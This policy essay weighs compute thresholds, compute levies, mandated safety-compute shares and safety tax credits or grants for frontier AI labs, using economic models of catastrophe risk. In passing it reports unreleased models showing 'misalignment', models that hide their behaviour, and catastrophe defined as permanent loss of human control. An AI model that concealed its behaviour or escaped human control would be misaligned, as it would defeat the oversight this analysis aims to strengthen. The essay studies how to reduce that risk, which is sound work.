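Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, it falls tenfold in log 10 / log *g* years. That is about 2.1 years when *g* is 3 and about 1.3 years when *g* is 6.

If a model needs 10²⁵ FLOP today, then at the threefold rate a lab could build an equally capable one with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP next year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ the year after. At the sixfold rate, it would need only 4.6 × 10²² after three years, which is below even the 10²³ that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. Anyone with that much compute could then build a model as dangerous as today's without crossing either threshold.

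To keep catching that capability, the EU would have to cut its threshold each year by two thirds at the threefold rate or five sixths at the sixfold rate. But the compute used to train machine-learning models has also grown, doubling about every six months since the early 2010s, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026). At that pace, a company whose runs use 10²⁴ FLOP today would reach 10²⁵ in about 20 months, even if it stayed well behind the leading labs.

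A fixed compute threshold can miss efficient models that are dangerous and cover large models that are no longer unusual. Lowering it would cover more of the dangerous models, but also more of the ordinary ones. The right adjustment depends on what the threshold is for. If a government wants to monitor the leading labs, it should raise the threshold as training runs grow. If it wants to monitor every model that could, for example, help someone build a weapon, it should lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, and accept that it will regulate more companies.

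### Taxing chips or taxing use

A levy charges for every unit of compute, so it can affect a lab's decisions at any scale. The government must also choose what to tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, distinguish between taxing the stock of computing hardware and taxing its use.

A tax on the stock of chips falls on their owners, even when the chips sit idle. Economists treat it as a tax on capital, because it makes data centres less profitable to build. A tax on use might apply to tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and produces. Korinek and Lockwood would charge it only when a consumer buys an AI service, which would make it much like a sales tax.

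Korinek and Lockwood would exempt businesses from the tax because of a standard result in economics called production efficiency. If a government taxes something that firms use to make other things, the firms switch to worse methods and the economy produces less. A drug company might run fewer AI searches for new compounds because of the tax, even though they were the cheapest method. The government could have raised the same money by taxing what consumers buy. Korinek and Lockwood therefore see taxes on chips mainly as a tool for a much later economy, in which autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of it for purposes other than human consumption.

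Irwin and colleagues develop the tax on use in more detail, with the example of a 10 percent tax on the amount billed for tokens. The government where the customer lives would collect it, so countries without data centres would also receive revenue. A lab could misreport its token count, and the same sentence can contain different numbers of tokens in different languages and models. Irwin and colleagues would therefore have the cloud company audit the count from outside. If that failed, the next step would be a standard rate based on average use, followed if necessary by direct inspection of the model.

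### Levies for risk and levies for lost wages

These proposals are designed to raise money. Governments depend heavily on taxes on wages, and Korinek and Lockwood ask how governments could pay for public services if AI did most of the work. They explicitly leave aside taxes meant to change behaviour, including taxes on the risks of AI development. A levy to reduce those risks would need almost the opposite design.

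Korinek and Lockwood advise exempting AI development from compute taxes, but development is one of the main things a levy on risk should tax. A token tax on consumers would apply when someone asks a chatbot for a recipe, but not when a lab trains its next model or tests its agents' ability to break into computers. By making it less profitable to serve consumers, the tax could even lead a lab to move some chips to training. But it also lowers the income a lab can expect from its next model, so the overall effect on training is unclear.

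The two kinds of levy also succeed in different ways. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel point out that a tax that sharply reduces AI use also shrinks the tax base, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. A finance ministry wants a stable base, but a regulator trying to reduce risk should welcome a smaller one, provided the dangerous activity has stopped and not moved elsewhere.

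A compute tax probably could not replace wage taxes. The think tank ITIF, in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, calculates that labour's share of national income, about 57 percent, would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. It finds that the share has fallen by only about 0.1 percent a year over the past 73 years. That record is reassuring about gradual automation but is weak evidence about an economy in which machines can do nearly all jobs, the case that worries Korinek and Lockwood.

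Yet even Korinek expects a compute tax to raise only "a little bit of money", as the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) quotes him in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. Gordon and Patel would rather tax capital income more effectively, since much of the gain from AI is likely to go to capital.

### The case against compute levies

The most common objection is that a levy would slow useful innovation. ITIF notes that official forecasts put American productivity growth at only 1.4 percent a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with more than 3 percent in many years of the 1960s, and it expects AI to help close the gap. Albrecht adds that a compute tax would raise costs for everything that depends on compute, from drug discovery to fraud detection.

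This objection is strong against a tax that only raises revenue but weaker against a tax on harm, because the untaxed price is too low. Albrecht accepts the principle but doubts that anyone knows which way the price is wrong, since compute may also benefit outsiders, for example when one firm's experience makes AI cheaper for others. If an hour on a group of chips causes $5 of expected harm to outsiders and gives them $3 of benefits, the right tax is $2. If the benefits are $6, the right policy is a $1 subsidy. Albrecht is fairly sceptical of both kinds of estimate, but leaving compute untaxed also relies on an estimate that the harms and benefits are equal.

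Relocation is a more practical problem. Albrecht expects a levy in the United States alone to push training runs to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever electricity prices and taxes are low. ITIF says that AI companies have already begun looking abroad for sites as American governments resist new data centres, with Brazil and Mexico attracting investment. If a lab simply moves its training abroad, the levy doesn't reduce the risk, and the lab can still sell the finished model to Americans. A sales tax is harder to avoid by moving, but it doesn't apply to training, so it does less to address the danger of building a more powerful model.

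Efficiency gains weaken levies as well as thresholds. Gordon and Patel warn that the base of a compute tax shrinks as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a government charges $2 for every 10¹⁸ FLOP, so a lab pays $20 million in tax on a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the tax on an equally capable model falls to $2.2 million after two years, although the model is no safer. The total base may still grow, because labs tend to use efficiency gains to train stronger models, but the levy per unit of capability falls. The levy also gives labs another reason to look for methods that use less compute, and those methods make it easier for others to build dangerous models.

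A levy on compute also gives a lab no reward for isolating its tests better. The government could charge a lower rate to labs that pass a security audit, but then officials would have to judge each lab's precautions, and a tax is attractive partly because it avoids such judgments. In a race, a levy also changes each competitor's compute costs, and the section "How competition between labs changes the effect of each instrument" covers the effects of that change.

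Finally, the rules have to define what the levy covers. Albrecht asks whether it would include a chip rendering a video game or a phone correcting spelling. A narrow definition encourages companies to relabel their work to avoid the levy, while a broad one taxes everything with a processor. Every exemption, such as one for medicine or climate research, invites lobbying.

### What supporters answer

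Faivre and Cen accept many of these limits, including relocation, measurement problems and slower innovation. They answer that a tax should work alongside other rules, and that governments should choose what to tax according to the harm they want to reduce. In their data centre example, a tax on electricity use encourages efficiency, while a tax on reserved capacity encourages companies to make their demand more predictable, so that local residents don't pay for power lines the companies never fully use. The same reasoning would favour a levy on very large training runs over a tax on all chips if the aim is to make labs think harder before building stronger models.

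They also argue that taxes are practical because companies already know how to file them and governments know how to audit them, whereas many AI regulations need new inspectors and testing methods. In the United States, Congress can pass a tax through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. Other bills often need a supermajority to overcome a filibuster.

Faivre and Cen say that taxing a measurable activity can avoid disputes about what counts as AI. This is true of a tax on all the electricity a data centre uses, but such a tax also falls on harmless computing. A tax that singles out AI is more targeted but leads to arguments over definitions. For example, Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity behind a search engine counts as AI-related if the search results later help to train a model.

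Their most persuasive suggestion may be to use the levy's revenue for oversight. A levy that only has to pay for inspectors and auditors can be small, so it would drive away little investment. The levy alone would hardly change what labs do, but the inspectors might. A government could also spend the money on safety research, which is part of the case for combining instruments.

### Requiring a share for safety research

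A government can also regulate how labs divide their compute. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed in *How to pace the US frontier* that American labs use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research, the work of making models more powerful. The group is confident that such aggressive measures will make sense once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. The group would start testing a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent now.

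Requiring labs to devote at least 25 percent of all their compute to safety would change their behaviour a great deal. Gan reports that safety work took up about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026. Anthropic also uses compute for things other than research, so the minimum would require it to more than quadruple its safety compute. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a similar share, a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, to work on aligning superintelligent AI over four years.

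Enforcing the rule is difficult because safety research and capability research overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful, and the lab has an incentive to call it safety research. The AI Futures Project proposes making labs publish the work they do with their safety compute. If a lab used that compute to find a cheaper way of training models, it would pay for all the compute, but its rivals could use the published method too. The lab would do better to run that experiment on its other compute, where it can keep the results secret.

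The law sets how much compute a lab must use for safety research, and having to publish the results discourages the lab from passing off capabilities work as safety work, because publication would help its rivals. Rivals also get the safety results. But the rule only guarantees that the compute gets used. A lab could meet its quota with large, uninformative experiments and keep its best researchers on capabilities.

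If labs had to publish everything, they might keep their newest models and code out of safety experiments, and researchers would then learn less about the systems that matter most. The AI Futures Project would therefore let labs withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and ask auditors for further exceptions. It would start with a minimum safety share of about 5 percent, low enough to do little damage if labs spent all of it on capabilities, and raise the figure once the system worked.

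A lab could get around the 70 percent minimum for customers by selling computing to a friendly company, which would use it to generate training data and send the data back. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would forbid labs to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, and would give auditors broad access inside the labs.

Its members acknowledge that fixed shares are an imperfect proxy for risk. A constant share slows progress mostly at lower levels of capability, but they would prefer more time near the end. It also gives a lab no credit for withdrawing a model that misbehaves. Ideally, they would limit each lab's estimated risk directly, but that would depend on assessors' judgments, which labs could influence by lobbying and a hostile government could abuse. That month, the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed a more conditional approach. It would identify the kinds of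 automated AI research most likely to pose severe risks and, only after a set threshold is crossed, encourage labs to move resources to serving customers or safety work.

### Who should give up the compute

A lab that has to do more safety research can take the compute from customers or from capability research. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares these two options. Its model starts with 50 percent of compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers, the same shares as in Gan's work on racing labs. It covers 18 months, the time it would take at full speed to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

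Each month has some chance of a catastrophe, defined here as a permanent loss of human control over AI. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. At the starting shares, half of this knowledge comes without dedicated compute, for example from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so quadrupling the share doubles that part.

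A regulator tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the 18 months. No level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the lab.

If customers give up the compute, their share can fall from 45 to about 35 percent before the regulator reaches the limit. In the model, the value of services also grows with the square root of that share, so it falls by about 11.5 percent (√(35.2/45) ≈ 0.885). The safety share rises from 5 to almost 15 percent, which makes knowledge grow about 36 percent faster, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent.

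Taking the compute from capability research does more for safety than taking it from customers. It supports the same safety work and also slows development, so more knowledge accumulates before each stronger model arrives. Gan finds that each unit of compute taken from research removes 25 percent more danger than a unit taken from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the end of the 18 months, when the lab no longer needs chips for capability research and can use them to serve customers.

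The better source therefore depends on how much of that compute customers can eventually use. Under Gan's main assumptions, the break-even point is a customer share of 63.5 percent after development ends. If customers can use all the freed chips, their share rises to 95 percent, delay causes large losses, and customers should give up the compute. If the freed chips are unsuitable for serving customers, the customer share stays at 45 percent, customers lose little from delay, and capability research should give up compute too.

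In this scenario, when the compute is moved to safety research matters more than where it comes from. Knowledge gained early reduces all later danger, and customers lose less early on, when the lab has fewer chips and weaker models. Of the plans Gan tested that take compute from customers, the best starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and returns to 5 percent halfway through the rise in capability. This lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51 percent without delaying development or exceeding the limit on lost services. The sum of the monthly risks falls by about half. It also falls by about half if the probability of catastrophe starts at 25 percent, which the plan lowers to 14 percent.

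These figures rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75 percent and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose members say they are highly uncertain about both the speed of development and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan also had to assume how productive safety research is, and chose a value at which a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The model therefore can't show that extra safety compute would work this well, because Gan assumed its effectiveness.

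The advice about who should give up compute also depends on how compute is divided at the start. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent, it should give some up no matter what customers can use later. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 62 percent of its compute spending in 2025 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and at least 73 percent did in the first half of 2026. If all of that counted as research, the advice would have reversed within a year. But the figures include free users and internal work, so research's share could still be below 64 percent. The advice also changes if customers value extra compute more or less than the square root implies.

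Gan's formula for development speed can be used to estimate roughly how much delay the AI Futures Project's minimums would cause. Cutting capability research from 50 to 5 percent of compute would stretch the 18 months to about 33, a delay of 15 months. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as using another 5 percent of compute for capability research. In that case the period would last about 28 months, a delay of 10. The group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped. On these numbers, the rule would keep the United States ahead only if some of the safety research also made models more powerful.

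## How safety subsidies work, and what they can fail to buy

A subsidy pays for safety research with public money, whereas a required safety share makes the lab pay. Labs and researchers can turn a subsidy down, so the government has to offer enough to change what they do. It also has to describe the research it wants well enough to avoid paying for something else.

### Ways to pay for safety research

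Governments can give grants to outside researchers, tax credits to labs, or computing time to either. They can also pay only for results, through a prize or a purchase guarantee, which is a promise to buy a product that meets certain requirements. The usual terms are below, though individual schemes can differ.

| Channel | Who chooses the research | Who owns the result | When the money arrives |
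|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Researchers propose, the funder selects | Usually the researchers or their institution | During the project |
| Tax credit | The lab, within the legal definition | The lab, though it may have to publish | After the lab has spent its own money |
| Computing time | Researchers propose, the operator selects | Usually the researchers | During the project, as computing time |
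| Prize | The funder sets the goal, entrants choose the method | Usually the winner, though it may have to publish | After success |
| Purchase guarantee | The buyer sets the requirements, the seller chooses the method | The seller | On delivery |

Whether a subsidy is paid before or after the work determines who loses money when a project fails. Suppose a project costs $1 million and has a 20 percent chance of success. Funding such projects with grants costs the government $5 million per success on average. A prize would also have to be about $5 million, because a team that wins one time in five has to recover the cost of all five attempts. But the team must find the money for those attempts itself, which a lab can do far more easily than a university group. A government that gives grants has to pick promising projects, while one that offers prizes has to recognise success, which is hard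 when there is no agreed test of whether a model is safe.

Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, would use several of these channels together. In AI Frontiers, he proposes a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year. Winners would have to publish some of their safety practices or tools. He models the medal on the Baldrige quality award, which carries no cash. An analysis for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the award, estimated its benefits at about 820 times its costs. Arbel also notes that worksites in a federal safety recognition programme have injury rates about 50 percent below their industries' averages. But safer worksites are more likely to qualify, so the comparison doesn't show how many injuries the recognition prevented.

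Arbel's example for purchases is Operation Warp Speed, in which the US government used its buying power to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. He would give labs that lead on safety priority in federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data. A vaccine has to pass a clinical trial before anyone uses it, but officials buying a safe AI system would first have to decide what the equivalent trial is.

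### Existing grants and computing schemes

One of the largest public programmes is the Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems act as people intend. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round provided more than £27 million for over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The institute is a government body, but charities and companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, also fund the programme. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) lists £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services.

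The fund had £15 million when it opened in July 2025. OpenAI later added £5.6 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is about a fifth of the total. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes OpenAI as saying that its money doesn't influence how the institute selects projects. But the institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder score applications by its own criteria, so a company could favour some projects over others.

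Universities, non-profits and companies could apply. Applicants who passed a first screening spent four weeks improving their proposals with a sponsor from the institute, and a separate panel then assessed them. The fund pays winners monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, and gives advances only in exceptional cases. This protects the government from paying for work that nobody does, but it is harder on a new group with no cash to pay salaries in the first month. The fund covers all eligible costs, and the institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* lets applicants add 20 percent of their labour costs for overheads.

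Short projects can also limit what a grant buys. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the institute recommends four to six months for projects it funds directly and six to 24 months for the programme in general. One applicant pointed out that a start within two weeks of the funding decision left no time to recruit. Such a grant suits an existing team and does less to bring new people into the field.

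Researchers also need to know whether more money will follow, because a university that can't count on a second grant will hesitate to hire someone for three years. In February 2026 the department announced that a second round would open that summer. The institute has since closed applications and considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

The UK AI Security Institute also runs a smaller Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and non-profits anywhere in the world. The institute's *Grants* asks applicants for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This tests for additionality, the share of subsidised work that would not have happened without the subsidy. A university group with no other funder can honestly pass this test, but officials would find it much harder to check the same claim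 from a lab with billions of dollars.

The United States offers computing time through a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* reports that senators from both parties reintroduced a bill in 2026 to make the resource permanent. It would give researchers, teachers and students access to computing, data and AI models. Safety is only one of its purposes, so additional public computing time may not go to safety research.

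Some labs give away computing time too. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for its Tinker service to people studying the safety of openly released models. The company chooses the recipients, who have to work on its platform.

### A 25 percent credit for labs

In 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked Congress to give labs a tax credit for safety research. Axios expected lawmakers to accept the credit more readily than new rules, which Republicans had almost no interest in passing.

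Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a tax credit worth 25 percent of qualifying spending. To claim it, a lab would have to spend more than it did the year before and publish both its findings and an up-to-date policy on how it assesses and handles risks. It could withhold details that would endanger security. The US Treasury and Internal Revenue Service would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years.

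Suppose a lab raises its safety spending from $100 million to $140 million. It would receive $35 million if the credit applied to all its spending, but only $10 million if it applied to the increase. The proposal isn't entirely clear about which it means. ARI's own explanation, Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, calculates the credit from a developer's qualifying investments and makes higher spending than the previous year a separate condition, which suggests $35 million. But Haykel also says that the condition keeps the credit from subsidising existing investments, which fits $10 million better. His worked example doesn't settle the question, because it gives a figure of $10 million for a fictional company that invests $40 million but doesn't give the company's spending for the previous year.

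There is a second ambiguity in that example. A tax credit normally comes straight off the tax bill, but Haykel describes the $10 million as income on which the company pays no tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, exempting $10 million of income saves $2.1 million. The lab in the first example could therefore receive any of four amounts:

| What the 25 percent applies to | Saving if the credit comes off the tax bill | Saving if it exempts income from tax |
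|---|---|---|
| All $140 million | $35 million | $7.35 million |
| The $40 million increase | $10 million | $2.1 million |

The largest figure is a quarter of the lab's safety spending. The smallest is 1.5 percent, which few research directors would notice. A lab that makes a loss has no income tax to reduce, so it would gain nothing from either version. Haykel suggests that such a lab could receive the credit as cash or sell it to another company.

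Both ways of using last year's spending as a baseline cause problems. If exceeding the baseline earns a lab a 25 percent tax credit on all its spending, a lab that spends $100 million again gets nothing, while one that spends $101 million gets $25.25 million off its taxes. A lab would therefore spend the extra $1 million even on useless research. If it kept raising its spending by 1 percent a year, the government would pay about $264 million over ten years for $57 million of extra research.

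If a credit covers only the increase over last year's spending, spending more this year raises the baseline for next year. Suppose the credit is 25 percent and a lab's spending keeps growing. An extra $1 million this year earns the lab $250,000 now but cuts next year's credit by the same amount. The lab gains only the use of $250,000 for a year, worth about $25,000 at 10 percent interest, so the 25 percent credit works like one of about 2.5 percent. Congress could avoid this by fixing the baseline at, for example, a lab's average spending in the three years before the law, though that baseline would become less useful as the lab grew.

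### Credits for research and for buyers

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's 2026 scheme combines a credit for safety research with a credit for buyers of safe AI products. It would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed an earlier draft, says the research credit would cover spending that officials can verify, such as alignment research, testing systems against attacks, and work on explaining how AI systems reach decisions. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would begin with broad categories and refine them later, because they think waiting for exact measures would favour capability research.

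The buyers' credit pays for a safe product, regardless of how the lab developed it. Arbel suggests giving businesses a credit of, say, 10 percent on the tokens they buy from a certified AI service. If a lab sold $1 billion of certified services a year, its customers would receive $100 million in credits. The lab would benefit equally whether it had discovered a new safety method or copied one from a rival. The credit is therefore better at spreading known methods than at paying for discoveries.

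Arbel's proposal would also reach foreign labs that sell to Americans. His precedent is the American tax advantage for energy-efficient products, which led Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers to redesign theirs. Efficiency is easier to measure than AI safety, since anyone can meter a refrigerator's electricity use. Arbel wants certificates to cover properties such as resistance to attack and to deceptive behaviour. He accepts that nobody has a full set of criteria yet, and would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year. Certification can also change how labs race, and the section "How competition between labs changes the effect of each instrument" examines when subsidies tied to certification help.

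Taking back earlier credits gives labs only a fairly weak reason to be careful. If a lab has received $35 million in credits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $200 million of harm, its expected loss is $350,000 from repaying the credits, compared with $2 million under full liability. The most reckless lab could avoid even this penalty by never claiming the credits, since it would then have nothing to repay.

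The earlier draft also included tax surcharges for preventable safety risks, which could apply to every lab. But tax officials would have to decide what a lab could have prevented, much as a court does in a negligence case. The surcharges would also be an unreliable source of research funding, because they would raise money only after something had gone wrong.

Arbel's political argument for these credits is that they work when legislators won't pass mandates, but this has weakened since he made it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 2026) described three serious bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. None was law, but legislators were at least considering more than rewards.

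### Paying for work already planned

A subsidy wastes money when it pays for research that would have happened anyway. The cost of each extra dollar of research is the credit divided by the increase in research spending it caused. If the lab in the example would have stayed at $100 million without the credit, the government pays $35 million for $40 million of extra research, or 88 cents per extra dollar. If the lab had planned to spend $130 million, the credit causes only $10 million of extra research, at $3.50 per extra dollar. If it had planned to spend $140 million, the government pays $35 million and the credit causes no extra research.

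Applying the credit only to the increase lowers these costs to 25 cents and $1 in the first two cases. In the third, the government still pays $10 million for nothing. Last year's spending is a good baseline only if a lab's safety budget would otherwise stay flat. In a fast-growing industry, a lab might expand its safety team along with everything else and qualify every year without changing its plans. It could then spend the credit on chips for capability research.

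Arbel's evidence that credits can redirect research is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a credit for work on rare diseases. Regulators approved hundreds of drugs for these diseases in the following decades, but the companies would have developed some of them anyway. The Act also gave the companies seven years of exclusive sales, so the number of approvals can't show how much the credit contributed.

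A stronger test would use the Act's cut-off, which is 200,000 American patients for most drugs. If the law caused new research, clinical trials should have increased more for diseases just below that number than for those just above it. This comparison would measure the combined effect of the tax credit and the exclusive sales rights. The study could separate them by also tracking what happened when Congress cut the credit from 50 percent of testing costs to 25 percent in 2018.

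Arbel also says that the general American research credit has a long and successful history, but he doesn't estimate how much research it added. An estimate would help, though most companies that claim the credit are unlike frontier labs. The credit may let a small manufacturer do research it otherwise lacked the cash for, but a lab that can raise billions of dollars may not respond the same way.

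### Whether rich labs lack money

OpenAI's 2023 pledge suggests that a lab can have plenty of resources and still give safety research very little. The company promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its compute, but a source told Fortune (2024) that nobody ever specified how to calculate that share. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the pledge's four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

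All of Fortune's sources agreed that the team never received anything close to 20 percent. Tech Brew, citing a *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Haykel notes that OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, wrote when he resigned that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

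Arbel accepts that labs have money, but argues that the orphan drug credit worked on rich companies too, because it changed where they spent their next dollar. A safety credit would likewise influence a research director deciding which team gets the next group of chips.

This holds if the lab can buy more chips. Suppose an hour of computing costs $2, and a 25 percent credit reduces that to $1.50 for safety research. The lab will add safety experiments that it values at between $1.50 and $2 per hour of computing.

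The credit works less well if the lab already has every chip it can get, because safety research then has to take chip-hours from capability research. If a chip-hour is worth $6 to the lab in capability research and $4 in safety research, the credit has to exceed $2 to move it. It provides only 50 cents, because the government calculates it from the price of the chips, not from what the lab gives up. The same is true of a researcher who could work on either. A larger credit could close the gap, and the section "When two instruments do better than one" covers how to choose the rate. The AI Futures Project's compulsory safety share would move the chips to safety research however much they were worth in capability research.

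A lab's priorities can also change for reasons unrelated to subsidies. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, Sam Altman said in an interview quoted by thezvi that OpenAI was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". The breach and the models' behaviour probably mattered much more to that decision than a 25 percent credit would have.

Outside researchers are more likely to lack money and compute, so a grant can do more for them, but they can't easily study a model that a lab hasn't released. When OpenAI announced its grant to the Alignment Project, it said that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that it wanted to support ideas people can pursue outside the labs. Grants to outside researchers suit theoretical work and experiments on open models. Work on a lab's newest systems requires either the lab's own staff or an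 agreement to give outsiders access.

### Relabelling capability work as safety work

A credit for safety research, like a required safety share, gives a lab a reason to relabel its other work as safety research. ARI's definition would make this easy because it covers eight areas, including alignment, fairness, data privacy and "human-AI collaboration". A lab that trains a chatbot to understand its customers better could plausibly claim the work as human-AI collaboration, even though it would do the work anyway to sell more subscriptions.

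According to Arbel, the most serious objection to research subsidies is that labs could divert the money to capabilities. He answers in AI Frontiers that labs already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities, so elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy would be economically irrational, especially given the possible damage to their reputations.

But a lab can relabel spending without changing its research plans. If it described $40 million of its planned research as safety work on its tax return, it would earn $10 million at a rate of 25 percent. The incentive is stronger if all safety spending counts once a lab exceeds last year's total. A lab that spent $100 million on safety both years could then relabel $1 million of other work and collect $25.25 million.

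Arbel's point about reputation has some force against outright fraud. Suppose the lab has a 20 percent chance of getting caught, in which case it loses the $10 million credit. Cheating pays on average unless getting caught also costs it more than $40 million in fines and lost business. A scandal could well cost a large lab that much. But a lab that stretches a vague definition may not be breaking any law, and few customers would leave over a disputed line in its accounts. OpenAI's record is also discouraging, since the prospect of bad publicity didn't make it deliver the compute it had publicly pledged.

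Audits are the other defence. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, a 2025 draft by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposes that the IRS draw on its experience with research credits, require detailed safety records, and use the industry's benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems). Narotzki warns that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge such claims and would need training or outside help.

Arbel himself points out that scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable, even if the lab has done no special safety work. An auditor who relied on these scores could credit a lab for safety research when it had only built a more capable model. The auditor could instead compare a model's safety score with those of similarly capable models, but this would require reliable measures of both safety and capability. Arbel's proposed public safety leaderboard has the same weakness. He says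 a lab can't fake the achievement needed to reach the top, but if the tests track capability, the lab with the most capable model may get there without any special safety work.

As with a required share, having to publish the work discourages a lab from including its most valuable training methods. But a lab loses nothing by publishing an ordinary product improvement that its rivals already know about. ARI's security exception also needs limits, or a lab could claim the credit after removing everything useful from the paper.

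### Safety research that speeds up capabilities

Even honest safety research can make AI systems more capable. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of cybersecurity, where the skills a model needs to find and repair a flaw can also help an attacker exploit it. The company suspects that some skills, such as detecting attacks and strengthening systems against them, help defenders more than attackers. One project it wants to fund would test whether developers can train a model in those skills while improving its ability to attack as little as possible.

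Safety research can also increase risk by making labs more willing to deploy their systems. Suppose a subsidised method cuts the expected harm from each deployed system by 20 percent. If labs respond by deploying 25 percent more systems, total expected harm does not change, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If they deploy 30 percent more, it rises by 4 percent. The benefits of the extra systems may still make them worth deploying, but the subsidy will not have reduced the risk.

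Publication makes this trade-off harder. The government wants rivals to use the safety results, which is why ARI would require labs to publish them. But rivals also get any capability gains, and so do labs in countries with weaker rules. A funder could favour work with fewer commercial uses, such as better isolation for dangerous tests or ways to detect a model that is hiding its behaviour. These methods can still lead a lab to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

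Arbel argues that safety incentives have "positive expected value, with little downside", because they cost little and don't prevent governments from passing stronger rules later. This is convincing for research that reduces danger without making AI much more useful, but less so for research that removes the main obstacle to selling a more powerful system. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, 2023) finds that subsidising a somewhat more safety-conscious lab can often be harmful.

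## When two instruments do better than one

Liability, compute rules and safety subsidies each leave part of the problem unsolved, so a government could try combining them. This section assumes that the government knows how much harm frontier AI does and how far safety research would reduce it. The section "Setting the instruments when the risk cannot be priced" drops this assumption.

### One instrument for each target

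In the 1950s the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen worked out that a government needs at least as many independent policy instruments as it has independent targets, a result known as Tinbergen's rule. He described the economy as a set of equations in which some variables are targets, such as the level of employment, and others are instruments the government controls, such as a tax rate. With two targets and one instrument, the government can set the instrument to reach one target, but it will reach the other only by luck.

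For frontier AI, the targets might be the amount of compute labs use and the amount of safety research they do. A tax on chips and a tax on computing time would not be enough to reach both targets, because both taxes make compute more expensive and neither funds research. In Tinbergen's sense, they are nearly one instrument. But the government doesn't have to match each instrument to a single target. Liability affects both compute and research, so a government that adds a subsidy has to account for liability when setting the subsidy rate.

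A government can't use the rule to decide whether a target is worth the cost of another instrument. The rule also assumes exact targets. A government that only wants to keep risk below some limit could manage with one instrument, though perhaps at a high cost. The targets can also be hard to count, because care is a third margin on which labs fall short, and a government might also set targets for competition or the position of foreign labs.

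Tinbergen's rule also assumes that each instrument works as intended. When instruments are flawed, a government may need two for a single target.

### A minimum standard alongside liability

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) considers firms that can spend money on care to make an accident less likely. An accident would do more harm at some firms than at others. Each firm knows how much harm its own accident would do, while the regulator knows only how that harm varies across the industry.

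If a firm spends *x* on care, an accident happens with probability *p*(*x*) and does harm *h*. The socially best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Under liability, the firm pays only if someone sues, which happens with probability *r*, and it can't pay more than its assets, *a*. The firm therefore minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *r* × min(*h*, *a*). A firm that could do $100,000 of harm, has $80,000 in assets and faces a 90 percent chance of a suit will take only as much care as if the harm were $72,000. If it had $60,000 in assets and faced a 50 percent chance of a suit, it would act as if the harm were $30,000.

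Under regulation, every firm has to meet the same standard, because the regulator can't tell the firms apart. The best single standard is the right level of care for a firm that poses an average level of danger. It makes the safer firms spend too much on care and lets the more dangerous ones spend too little.

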